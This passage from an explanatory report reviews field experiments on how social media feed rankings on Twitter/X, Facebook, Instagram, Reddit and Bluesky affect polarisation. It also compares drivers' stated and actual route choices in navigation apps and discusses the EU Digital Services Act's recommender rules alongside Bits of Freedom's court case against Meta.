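Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with time order. Yet users wanted the political tweets selected by the engagement ranking less than the ones they would have seen in time order, like the guests in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues who keep eating potato chips on impulse. Users slightly preferred the engagement ranking for tweets in general, so the problem is mainly with political tweets.

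Milli and colleagues built a third feed from stated preferences. Users had said whether they wanted to see others like each tweet. A "yes" scored 1, indifference 0 and a "no" −1. The feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets from the user's 20 or so. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the engagement ranking, and readers felt happier.

The new feed also had the side effect of showing fewer tweets from the other political side, which almost entirely explains why it was less partisan. It showed fewer tweets hostile to the reader's own side, but about as many hostile to the other side. People apparently dislike reading insults aimed at them more than insults aimed at their opponents. Compared with the engagement ranking, the new feed didn't significantly change how readers felt about either side.

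A small change to the objective reduced this problem. With only three possible scores, many tweets tie, and the researchers had been breaking ties at random. Suppose a user says "yes" to 14 tweets, four of them hostile to the other party. The feed has room for ten, so four are dropped at random. In another version, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, so the four hostile tweets would be dropped. That version greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side.

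These results come from a very small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. A larger pool might have included polite tweets from the other side that users would have welcomed. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Because everybody rated both lists once, the study can't show what would happen after weeks of reading only one of them.

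### Newest posts first on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta researchers ran a series of trials on Facebook and Instagram. In the best-known trial, which *Science* published in 2023, Andrew Guess of Princeton University and colleagues gave some users a feed that showed the newest posts first. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports samples of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

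In the 2020 US election studies, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academic lead authors had the final say over what they wrote. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, still thought Meta had shaped the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence, though he also called the studies rigorous.

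On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds in the time-ordered feed, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and content from politically opposed sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Content from moderate and mixed sources increased to make up the difference.

Users also spent about 21% less time on Facebook and 11% less on Instagram, and they liked, commented and reshared less. Some of that time went to other apps. Iyer reports that time on TikTok rose by 36%, or 2.19 hours over the study.

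The new feed had no significant effect on participants' affective polarisation, views on political issues, knowledge of the election or turnout. The trial was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations, so a bigger effect is unlikely, though a smaller one could have gone unnoticed. The new feed also had less incivility but more untrustworthy content, and the effects of these two changes may have partly cancelled out.

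Time order isn't an obvious replacement for engagement ranking. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that a time-ordered feed is a poor baseline for judging Facebook's algorithm, and that one with only friends' original posts would probably have performed very differently.

Related trials from the same project removed particular kinds of content:

| Content reduced on Facebook | Size of the change | Effect on polarisation |
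|---|---|---|
| Reshared posts | All removed | None detected |
| Posts from like-minded sources | Cut by about one third | None detected |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources | Cut by about 70% | None detected |

Removing reshares cut political news from 6.2% of the feed to 2.5% and reduced participants' knowledge of the news by about 0.07 standard deviations. Guess's explanation, quoted by Princeton SPIA, is that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. A company that removed reshares to stop misinformation would therefore also remove a lot of accurate news.

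*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a trial that included 23,377 users and measured eight attitudes, including belief in false claims. None of these attitudes changed measurably, although users saw less uncivil language. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that average users saw little from untrustworthy sources to begin with, because a small share of users accounted for most of the exposure.

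### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook changed its ordinary feed while Guess and colleagues were using it as their comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 "break-glass" measures around the election, some meant to make untrustworthy news less visible. Facebook also introduced its temporary "nicer news feed" in those weeks.

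Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% after the election. They argue that readers of the original study may wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation.

By a rough calculation, the gap in the original trial might have been about 32% instead of 41% without the emergency measures. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ordinary feed than in the time-ordered one, or about 59 such posts for every 100. If the measures had cut the ordinary feed's number by 24% throughout the trial, it would otherwise have been 59 / 0.76, or about 78, and the gap would have been 22%. But the drop began on 3 November, so it covers only a little over half of the trial, and correcting for that gives the estimate of 32%.

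Facebook's algorithm would therefore probably still have done better than chronological order on this metric, but by less than the study reported. The calculation mixes two definitions of "untrustworthy", and the drop comes from a before-and-after comparison. Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge in false claims about the election may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

The measures also make the results on attitudes harder to interpret. If the measures made the ordinary feed less polarising than usual, the trial could have missed a benefit that a chronological feed has at other times.

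Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, and they replied to the criticism in *Science*. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly said it was changing its algorithm, but that the researchers hadn't talked much about this among themselves. Outsiders still don't know when most of the 63 changes began or what exactly each one did.

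### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

Showing posts in time order changes many things about a feed at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the position of posts that express partisan hostility or antidemocratic views. *Science* published a later version in 2025.

In July and August 2024, the researchers recruited American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. A browser extension intercepted each user's feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked every political post for eight signs of hostility, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile, and these made up 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

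After three days with their ordinary feed, participants entered one of two week-long trials, each with its own control group. In the first trial, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the second, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics.

| Measure | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
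| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 degrees | −2.56 degrees |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The results are more convincing because the two trials shifted attitudes by similar amounts in opposite directions. But the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.11-degree gain runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. Few participants are likely to have guessed what the researchers were testing, since 74.2% noticed no effect on their experience of X.

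The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared when participants were surveyed the day after the trial ended. The researchers didn't check whether the change in warmth lasted longer than that.

In the 2024 version of the study, the changes had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Piccardi and colleagues add that a larger study might find an effect, though probably a small one.

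Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An engagement objective may therefore spread hostility mostly by promoting political posts in general. If so, a company could reduce hostility without giving up the engagement that political posts bring.

The trial took place during an election campaign and covered only people who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political. People who rarely see politics on X see fewer hostile posts, so reducing those posts would change their feeds less.

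### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between a "For You" feed, ranked by an algorithm, and a "Following" feed in time order. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on one of the two, chosen at random, for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 who finished, 76% had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest the time-ordered one, so the researchers could test the effects of both starting and stopping use of the algorithm.

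| Outcome (SD) | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | **+0.14** | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | **+0.11** | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | **+0.08** | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | **+0.12** | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the figures in bold are statistically significant. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 25.2% thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A small sample can't explain why turning the algorithm off had no effect, because that part of the experiment had 3,759 participants, compared with 1,206 in the part that tested turning it on.

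Following new accounts is a likelier explanation. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and more conservative posts, and posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the feed to 11.3%. People new to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. Conservative accounts would have supplied nine percentage points more of the posts in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Turning off the algorithm doesn't undo those follows, so someone who has used it for years may see many of the same accounts afterwards.

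This could also help explain the Facebook result, since nearly everyone in that trial had already spent years with the algorithm. But the people who had chosen time order on X may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as wanting more control over what they read. Reweighting the groups to match on age, education and other traits didn't remove the difference between turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

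The effects seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample is too small to be sure. About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's complete system, so their results don't show that predicting engagement made the feed more conservative. The company's choice of weights, the activity of conservative users and the posts the feed includes from accounts people don't follow could all have contributed. X had also changed owner less than a year earlier, and the researchers caution that the results may depend on the owner's preferences. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016.

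### Five alternative rankings for six months

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Judges chose three from a competition, and the organisers added the other two. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 American users, most of whom received one of the new rankings through a browser extension.

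| Ranking | What the extension did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Recommended posts in which politicians or groups defy their party's stereotype |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats |
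| Add News | Inserted articles from 95 credible and politically varied news sources |

The preregistered plan was to pool all five treatments. Together they reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The index includes the gap between how warmly people felt about the two parties, which narrowed by about 1.5 degrees as participants felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. Analysed separately, only "Add News" (0.044 SD) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (0.042 SD) had significant effects, though the estimates for the other three were also reductions.

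Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-degree effect with the long-term rise in American polarisation, about 0.6 degrees a year, so the effect offsets about two and a half years of that rise. This comparison makes a small effect sound large, because 1.5 degrees is only 1.5% of the thermometer's scale. A review of other ways to reduce polarisation found an average effect of 5.4 degrees, though mostly from one-off exercises whose effects may not last.

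The pooled result is also not very certain. The researchers tested ten main outcomes. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one crossing the usual 5% threshold by luck would be about 40%. Luck is a less likely explanation here because all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size.

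The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. Even Add News, which the competition judges picked to make people better informed, didn't raise scores on the news quiz.

Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Since a different ranking increased time on X, the site's own ranking was not already maximising it. This isn't surprising, because X's published formula adds up many predicted actions. However, the extension didn't work on phones, where most people use social media.

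Users reported a slightly worse experience on the platforms, with an overall drop of 0.038 SD. Most of this came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which had drops of 0.068 and 0.064 SD. Both put unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds, perhaps in place of posts they valued. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation about as much as Add News did, without a significant drop in users' experience, so it is the more attractive of the two for a company to try.

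### Rankings built for Bluesky and random posts in India

On most platforms, researchers can only alter a feed that the company has already ranked. Bluesky lets outsiders build the whole ranking, so a team led by William Brady of Northwestern University wrote three rankings and tested them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. According to Northwestern University (2026), the 2,000 participants were Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans.

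Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes an experiment that compared three feed rankings. One maximised engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and one, called "diversified extremity", was meant to make feeds less extreme. The engagement ranking amplified moral, emotional and toxic content and made users worse at perceiving social norms, which changed their beliefs about other people. The other two exposed users to less contentious content, and people still enjoyed the platform. The article presents the result as a reason to hope for less hostile feeds.

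This comes closer to testing the objective than the trial of X's complete system did, because the researchers knew what each ranking was designed to achieve. However, Bluesky's users are not typical of social media users, and many joined because they disliked X.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, in which some users saw posts chosen at random instead of by the ranking algorithm. Their exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, mainly because users with a strong interest in toxic content spent less time on the platform. When these users saw toxic posts, they engaged with them more than before.

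The reason for a fall in exposure to toxic posts matters, because users may just be viewing fewer posts. Suppose a user sees 100 posts a day, 10 of them toxic. If the user gets bored with random posts and views only 73, of which 7.3 are toxic, exposure has fallen by 27% although the feed is as toxic as before. The user may be viewing the other 27 posts somewhere else.

### Which trials changed only the ranking

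In the example of three invented posts, only the weight on comments changed. Few of these experiments come that close.

| Experiment | New predictions needed | Pool of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, stated preference | None, because users rated every tweet | Unchanged |
| Facebook and Instagram, newest first | None | Unclear |
| Facebook, no reshares | None | Smaller |
| X, hostile posts moved down | Hostility | Unchanged |
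| X, hostile posts added | Hostility | Posts from other participants' feeds added |
| X, algorithm on or off | None beyond X's own | Algorithm adds accounts the user doesn't follow |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge, both "Uprank" rankings | Bridging, and in one case toxicity | Unchanged |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge, other three | Several, including appeal to both parties | Posts added or replaced |

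The stated-preference feed is the clearest example of changing only the objective, since it reorders the same tweets without a new model. A company running it for everyone would have to predict people's answers, because it can't ask them about every tweet.

The two "Uprank" rankings could only reorder the 30 to 50 posts that the platform had already sent. If Facebook's ranking had left out a friendly post about a local dispute, the extension could not show it. A platform that used the same objective from the start could choose from hundreds of posts, so the trial may understate the effect the objective can have.

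None of these teams changed only the weights in a platform's own formula. Evidence about the effects of that kind of change still comes from inside the companies, for example from Facebook's tests of the angry reaction.

### Why attitudes change less than feeds

A ranking directly controls the order of posts, so researchers can change what people see by almost any amount. People's behaviour depends partly on their own choices, because they can scroll further, search for a topic or close the app. Their attitudes also depend on what they read, watch and talk about elsewhere.

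In the X trial, participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. Removing 91% of the hostile posts took away about 15 a day, or a little over 100 in the week. A two-degree effect from removing about 100 posts is, if anything, surprisingly large.

Duration isn't the main difference between the trials that found an effect and those that didn't, although Guess and colleagues suggest that three months may have been too short to change people's views. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after one week, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found a slightly smaller one after several months. The treatments differed, so the comparison is loose. Nobody has tested ten years of exposure. The accounts that people started following on X suggest that some effects accumulate, but others may not, since the anger vanished within a day.

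The trials disagree partly because of their limited precision. The Facebook trial could detect changes of about 0.03 SD or more, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found a change of 0.027 SD, so the results are compatible even though journalists would report one as "no effect" and the other as "less polarisation". A small average effect can also include a larger effect on a minority of users. If 5% of users changed by 0.3 SD and the rest not at all, the average would be 0.015 SD, too small for the Facebook trial to detect.

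Another possibility is that the rest of the network stayed the same. A Facebook user with a time-ordered feed still saw posts by friends whose own feeds used the ordinary ranking, and that ranking may have affected what those friends wrote and shared. Google avoided this problem by changing the routing for a whole city at once. Feed researchers could assign whole clusters of connected users to the same ranking, but none of these trials did.

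*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate what would happen if every user had a time-ordered feed. In the model, engagement falls by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, although it rises in about a third of the months studied, and attention spreads more evenly over the accounts that people already retweet. The average fall is consistent with the drop in activity in the trials. The model covers only retweets, so it can't show whether attitudes would change more if everyone switched.

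Producers had no reason to respond to any of these trials, since no politician writes differently because a few thousand people have a browser extension. But when Facebook changed its whole feed in 2018, a Polish party reported becoming more negative in response. Stray and colleagues expect producers' responses to make a better ranking more effective at full scale. That is plausible, but some producers would also learn which phrases the classifier rewards and add a compassionate opening to the same attack. Without a trial that covers a whole country or language, both the size and the direction of this effect are guesses.

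There is more support for the idea that people form their attitudes outside their feeds. Turning on X's algorithm changed people's opinions about current events, such as the investigations into Trump, but not which party they supported. Many people settle on a party long before they open an app, while current events are new to everyone. Cutting untrustworthy sources by 70% also had no measurable effect, as one would expect if most users rarely saw them.

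Experiments in which people leave a platform are a useful comparison because they remove far more content than any new ranking does. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, before the 2020 election, leaving Facebook lowered reported support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. If the effects of giving up Facebook for weeks are this hard to detect, a trial that only reorders posts needs a very large sample to detect any effect.

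## What people say they want from routes and feeds

A designer can know exactly how a feed affects people's attitudes without knowing whether they want it. The simplest way to find out is to ask them. Their answers, known as stated preferences, can cover things that no record of trips or clicks contains, such as whether a driver would give up two minutes to keep traffic away from a school. But a driver can say yes without having to take the detour, so the answer may not match what the driver would do.

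### The minutes drivers offer and the minutes they give

Vosough and Roncoli (2024), in *Achieving social routing via navigation apps*, compared what drivers said they would do with what some of the same drivers did. In autumn 2021, 66 drivers in Helsinki and Amsterdam imagined a 20-minute commute to the city centre. They said whether they would accept no extra time, or up to 2, 5 or 8 minutes, for a route with a social benefit. The researchers varied the benefit and what the driver would learn or receive in return.

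| Purpose of the longer route | Message or reward | Up to 2 min | Up to 5 min | Up to 8 min | Average limit (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid residential areas | Purpose only | 50% | 42% | 6% | 3.6 |
| Avoid school zones | Purpose only | 33% | 48% | 17% | 4.4 |
| Cut emissions | Purpose only | 29% | 55% | 12% | 4.3 |
| Avoid residential areas | News that 90% of other drivers comply | 30% | 50% | 15% | 4.3 |
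| Avoid residential areas | 10 points, worth €2 | 20% | 48% | 30% | 5.2 |
| Avoid residential areas | €1 in cash | 15% | 50% | 33% | 5.4 |

In the last column, "up to 5" counts as 5 minutes, and so on. A euro in cash raised the average limit by 1.9 minutes, which implies a value of about €32 an hour. That is plausible and not far from the €24 in the three-route example. Points worth twice as much, which drivers could spend on activities in the city, did not raise the limit any more than the cash did.

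Of the 66 drivers, 36 then used a TomTom navigation app that offered the fastest route alongside one that avoided residential areas or school zones. In the survey, 98% had said they would accept at least two extra minutes for either purpose. On the road, drivers took the longer route 49% of the time to avoid residential areas and 44% of the time to avoid school zones.

Some of the gap arises because the real detours were longer, averaging 4.5 minutes. When Vosough and Roncoli counted only detours that added 10% or less, the shares rose to 57% and 60%, still about 40 percentage points below the survey.

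A planner couldn't correct the survey answers just by halving them, because the pattern also differed from drivers' real choices. Drivers who said they cared a lot about the environment offered more minutes in the survey, but that attitude made no detectable difference to their real trips. Drivers accepted longer detours around school zones than around residential areas in the survey but, if anything, shorter ones in the app. In both settings, though, drivers over 50 gave up more time, and those with a university degree gave up less.

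With 36 drivers, 28 of them in Helsinki, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The drivers had also volunteered, and three quarters of the survey's respondents were men. Still, other researchers have found a similar gap. *Examining Digital Nudges to Influence Pro-Environmental Behavior* (2025) reports two field studies, with 320 tourists in all, in which prompts increased green intentions, but these were only weakly linked to behaviour.

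### How wording and layout change the choice

Stated preferences also depend on how researchers ask the question. In *Small change, big effect?*, Eckert, Müller and colleagues (2023) ran experiments in which people chose between routes while the researchers varied how Google Maps presented the fuel-efficient one. The wording greatly affected both how many people chose that route and how much time they would trade for lower emissions.

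They estimate that their best wording would save 80,000 tonnes of CO2 a year worldwide compared with Google's wording. That is about 3% of the 2.7 million tonnes that Google credited to fuel-efficient routing in 2024. The estimate assumes that drivers would do what they said.

Drivers in Vosough and Roncoli's survey were willing to give up more travel time for "safety" than for "liveability", a category that included avoiding residential areas. Yet a route that keeps cars away from homes could truthfully carry either label. Drivers would also give up more time when told that 90% of others complied, but not significantly more when told 50% or 70%. Actual compliance was about half, so an app that reported it honestly would have to use a message that made no clear difference.

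Layout can matter even more than wording. In *Attitudes, Time Pressure, and Behavior Change Techniques Affect Route Journey Planning Decisions* (2025), 600 people in the UK used a simulated app to book three trips in a fictional town. Each search gave six routes, three of them "green", which here meant travelling without a car. A travel card covered every option, so price didn't affect their choices.

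Half the participants got a plain app that alternated green and other routes. The other half got a persuasive app that listed green routes first, let users set a goal such as getting fit, and awarded points and badges. If they picked a route with a car, it showed a message saying that people with similar goals usually booked something else. The odds of choosing a green route were 5.39 times as high with the persuasive app. If 40% of people would choose green routes with the plain app, about 78% would with the persuasive one. The researchers introduced all these features together, so the effect of the list order can't be separated from that of the badges.

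Green choices also varied with time pressure. Compared with a trip under moderate pressure, the odds of a green choice were 0.48 times as high when a friend was waiting at the theatre, and 0.16 times as high for a picnic with no fixed start. If 70% chose green under moderate pressure, that would be 53% for the theatre and 27% for the picnic. The researchers suggest that moderate pressure helps people process information efficiently. But everyone booked the picnic first and the theatre last, so the differences could also come from practice or the type of trip. For example, people may prefer to drive to a picnic.

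### What people think should spread

Surveys about feeds have the same weaknesses, though their results look clear. In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, Rathje and colleagues surveyed 511 people matched to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. Respondents thought divisive posts, moral outrage, negative content and misinformation were likely to go viral but should not. They thought accurate, nuanced and educational content should go viral but was unlikely to. Most participants agreed, and their politics and amount of social media use made little difference.

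The respondents' broad agreement about categories of content doesn't make it easy to choose a new objective, because a feed has to rank individual posts and people disagree about which posts belong in each category. Hardly anyone will tell a researcher that misinformation should spread, but two people who both want more accurate news can disagree about whether a given article on immigration is accurate.

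When people judge real posts, they reveal preferences that don't show up when they are asked about categories of content. The Twitter users, for example, disliked insults aimed at their own side more than insults aimed at the other side. Someone can sincerely oppose divisive content in a survey and still say yes to a divisive tweet they agree with.

What people think should spread to everyone can also differ from what they want to see themselves. A user might think educational videos deserve a larger audience but prefer to watch football after work. If a company treated that opinion as a request and filled the user's feed with educational videos, the user would soon close it.

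### Whether to believe the answer or the behaviour

Economists have traditionally inferred what people want from what they choose, mainly because choosing one thing means giving up another. A driver who takes a detour past a school spends extra minutes on it, which shows that the detour was worth at least that much time to them at that moment. Records of behaviour also cover every user, not only those who answer a survey. And if a designer follows survey answers over behaviour, users may get what they think they ought to want.

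The argument for relying on people's considered answers starts from the idea that they scroll impulsively, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. The European Commission thinks that Facebook and Instagram encourage this. In preliminary findings from July 2026, it said that features such as highly personalised recommendations "shift the brain into 'autopilot mode'" (quoted in Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). Meta could be fined up to $12 billion if it doesn't disable autoplay and infinite scroll, according to *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the Commission is right, the time people spend scrolling on autopilot is poor evidence of what they value.

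Framing affects behaviour too. The two groups in the British experiment had the same six routes, but the app's layout drastically changed which ones they chose. Anyone who treats choices as preferences would have to conclude that the two groups wanted different things. People can also choose only among options they know about, so a driver's choices can't show a wish to save fuel if the app never mentions it.

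Much of the dispute is about why people act differently from how they said they would. A driver might agree to spend two extra minutes avoiding a school zone, then skip the detour because of a dentist's appointment. The survey didn't account for the appointment, so the driver's behaviour deserves more trust than the answer. Someone who says they want to stop at midnight but is still watching videos at one has probably learned nothing new, so in that case the answer deserves more trust. A company could partly separate these cases by asking people afterwards whether they would make the same choice again. Most of the drivers might say yes, while most of the late-night viewers might wish they had stopped.

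A setting that people choose in advance avoids some of the problems with both survey answers and single trips. A driver who turns on "avoid school zones" for all trips makes the decision calmly and then spends extra minutes driving because of it. If the setting is still on after three months, it is better evidence of what the driver wants than either of those.

### People who never open the app

Neither method covers people who are affected by routes or feeds but don't use them. The routes in Vosough and Roncoli's trial were meant to help residents and schoolchildren, but only drivers answered the questions.

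Suppose 1,000 drivers a day save half a minute each by using a street where 200 people live. Together they save 500 minutes, worth €200 if they value an hour at €24. Dividing this among the residents gives

€200 / 200 residents = €1 per resident per day

By this estimate, the shortcut is worth keeping only if the traffic nuisance amounts to less than €1 a day for the average resident. A navigation company knows to the second how much time drivers save, but its records contain nothing about how much the traffic bothers residents.

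Asking the residents would help, but their answers would be hypothetical too, and they might demand a quiet street however long the detour, because drivers would lose the time. A planner could instead compare house prices on quiet and busy streets, which reflect real spending, though that method gives more weight to people with money. The drivers in Helsinki and Amsterdam said they would give up 3.6 minutes on average to avoid residential areas, seven times what this shortcut saves. By their own account, most would accept the longer route, but their recorded trips suggest that many would take the shortcut if the app let them choose.

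Feeds also affect people who don't use them, for example when a political party changes its campaign to suit the ranking. Rathje and colleagues' sample is useful here because it represents the public rather than one platform's users. A company that surveys only its own users will miss people who left because they disliked the feed.

### What European law requires platforms to disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a right to some information about a feed's objective and some control over it. Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to state the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, it must let users switch between them at any time, with a control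 they can reach directly from the feed.

The platforms don't have to publish the weights. A 2021 draft would have required them to disclose the objective of the optimisation and the relative weight of each parameter, according to *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021), which quotes the news site Euractiv.

The company behind the invented feed could tell users, "We rank posts by how likely you are to like or comment on them, and comments count for more because they take more effort." That is true whether a long comment is worth 7 likes or 30, but the holiday photo comes first at 7 and the political dispute comes first at 30.

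Article 38 applies only to very large platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Prighter, it requires only that they offer at least one option "not based on profiling" for each recommender system. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their interests.

This restricts the data a platform can use for its predictions, but not the objective. A platform could comply by showing posts in time order, or by showing everyone the posts that attract the most comments. The second ranking uses no profile but still promotes posts that start quarrels. Users who want a different objective may therefore find that the legal alternative has the same objective and worse predictions.

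### A choice that Meta's apps kept forgetting

Facebook and Instagram already had a feed without profiling when the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in 2025. The group complained that users had trouble finding this feed and couldn't keep it selected. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the apps went back to the profiled feed after the user closed them. Someone who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to switch feeds about 300 times a month.

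On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice of feed and make the option easy to reach. Fabbri reports that the judges thought having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy. Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026 for all but about 4% of users, who had to wait until mid-March.

In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days at €100,000 a day. The court did not decide whether Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, because Meta had withdrawn its objections on that point and plans to raise them in a full trial. Meta has also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

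Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026) describes months of testing whether Meta had obeyed. Meta often shows different versions of the same screen to different groups, which made it hard to tell an experiment from a bug or a breach. The testers, who were on the winning side and had no obvious reason to be generous to Meta, concluded in August that it now seems to comply.

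Bits of Freedom also complained that switching to the feed without profiling removed important functions from the app. The courts did not rule on this because the group had not attached a demand to it. The missing functions are a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn from users' behaviour, because a user may return to the profiled feed just to recover a missing button, and Meta would record that as a preference for its ranking.

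### How many people change a default

A right to switch changes little if few people use it, and there are few published figures on how many do. In August 2025, the European Commission invited bids for research into how often users switch to a feed without profiling or adjust other settings. Fabbri, who describes the tender, leaves open whether users will use the control that Bits of Freedom won for them.

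The available figures measure what people want only indirectly. About a quarter of participants in the 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues were already using the time-ordered feed, but people who join a paid study of feeds may care more about feeds than most people do. The Ann Arbor drivers' tendency to pick the first route on the list is just as hard to interpret.

To measure the pull of a default, a company would have to assign it at random. Suppose half of new users start with engagement ranking and half with time order, and everyone can switch. A month later, 90% of those who started with engagement ranking still have it, and 15% of those who started with time order have switched to it. If nobody switches just to be contrary, the invented figures divide users like this:

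| Users | Share |
|---|---|
| Choose engagement ranking whatever the default | 15% |
| Choose time order whatever the default | 10% |
| Keep whichever feed the company gave them | 75% |

If this company had only offered engagement ranking as the default, it would have seen 90% of users keep it and might have concluded that 90% prefer it. In the experiment, only 15% wanted it enough to look for it.

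Meta could answer part of the question with records it already has. Dutch users' choices have persisted since January 2026 under a court order that doesn't cover the rest of the EU. Comparing how many people use the feed without profiling in the Netherlands and in Belgium, before and after the change, would show how much resetting people's choices had affected use of that feed. It would not show the effect of the default, because Dutch users still start with the profiled feed.

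According to *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems*, the European lawmaker Christel Schaldemose wanted recommender systems off unless users turned them on, but the proposal failed. Under it, legislators would have set the default instead of companies, and the default would still have influenced what users got. If 75% of users keep whatever default they are given, whoever sets it chooses the objective for all of them, and can't justify that choice by pointing out that they kept it.

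A company could instead make new users choose a feed before they see any posts. This gives a say to people who would never open the settings, but the company still writes the labels, and the wording may affect what people choose. "For you" sounds more appealing than "posts we predict you will react to", though both describe much the same feed. A fairer test would try several labels and check whether people make the same choice under each.

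A navigation app's default also affects people who can't change it, such as residents of the streets along the route. In Helsinki and Amsterdam, the TomTom app let drivers choose between the fastest route and one that avoided residential streets, and they chose the fastest about half the time. If the app had made the quieter route the default and let drivers opt out, fewer cars might have passed those homes even if drivers' preferences stayed the same. Drivers would need to know that the default added a few minutes to their trip to decide whether to keep it.
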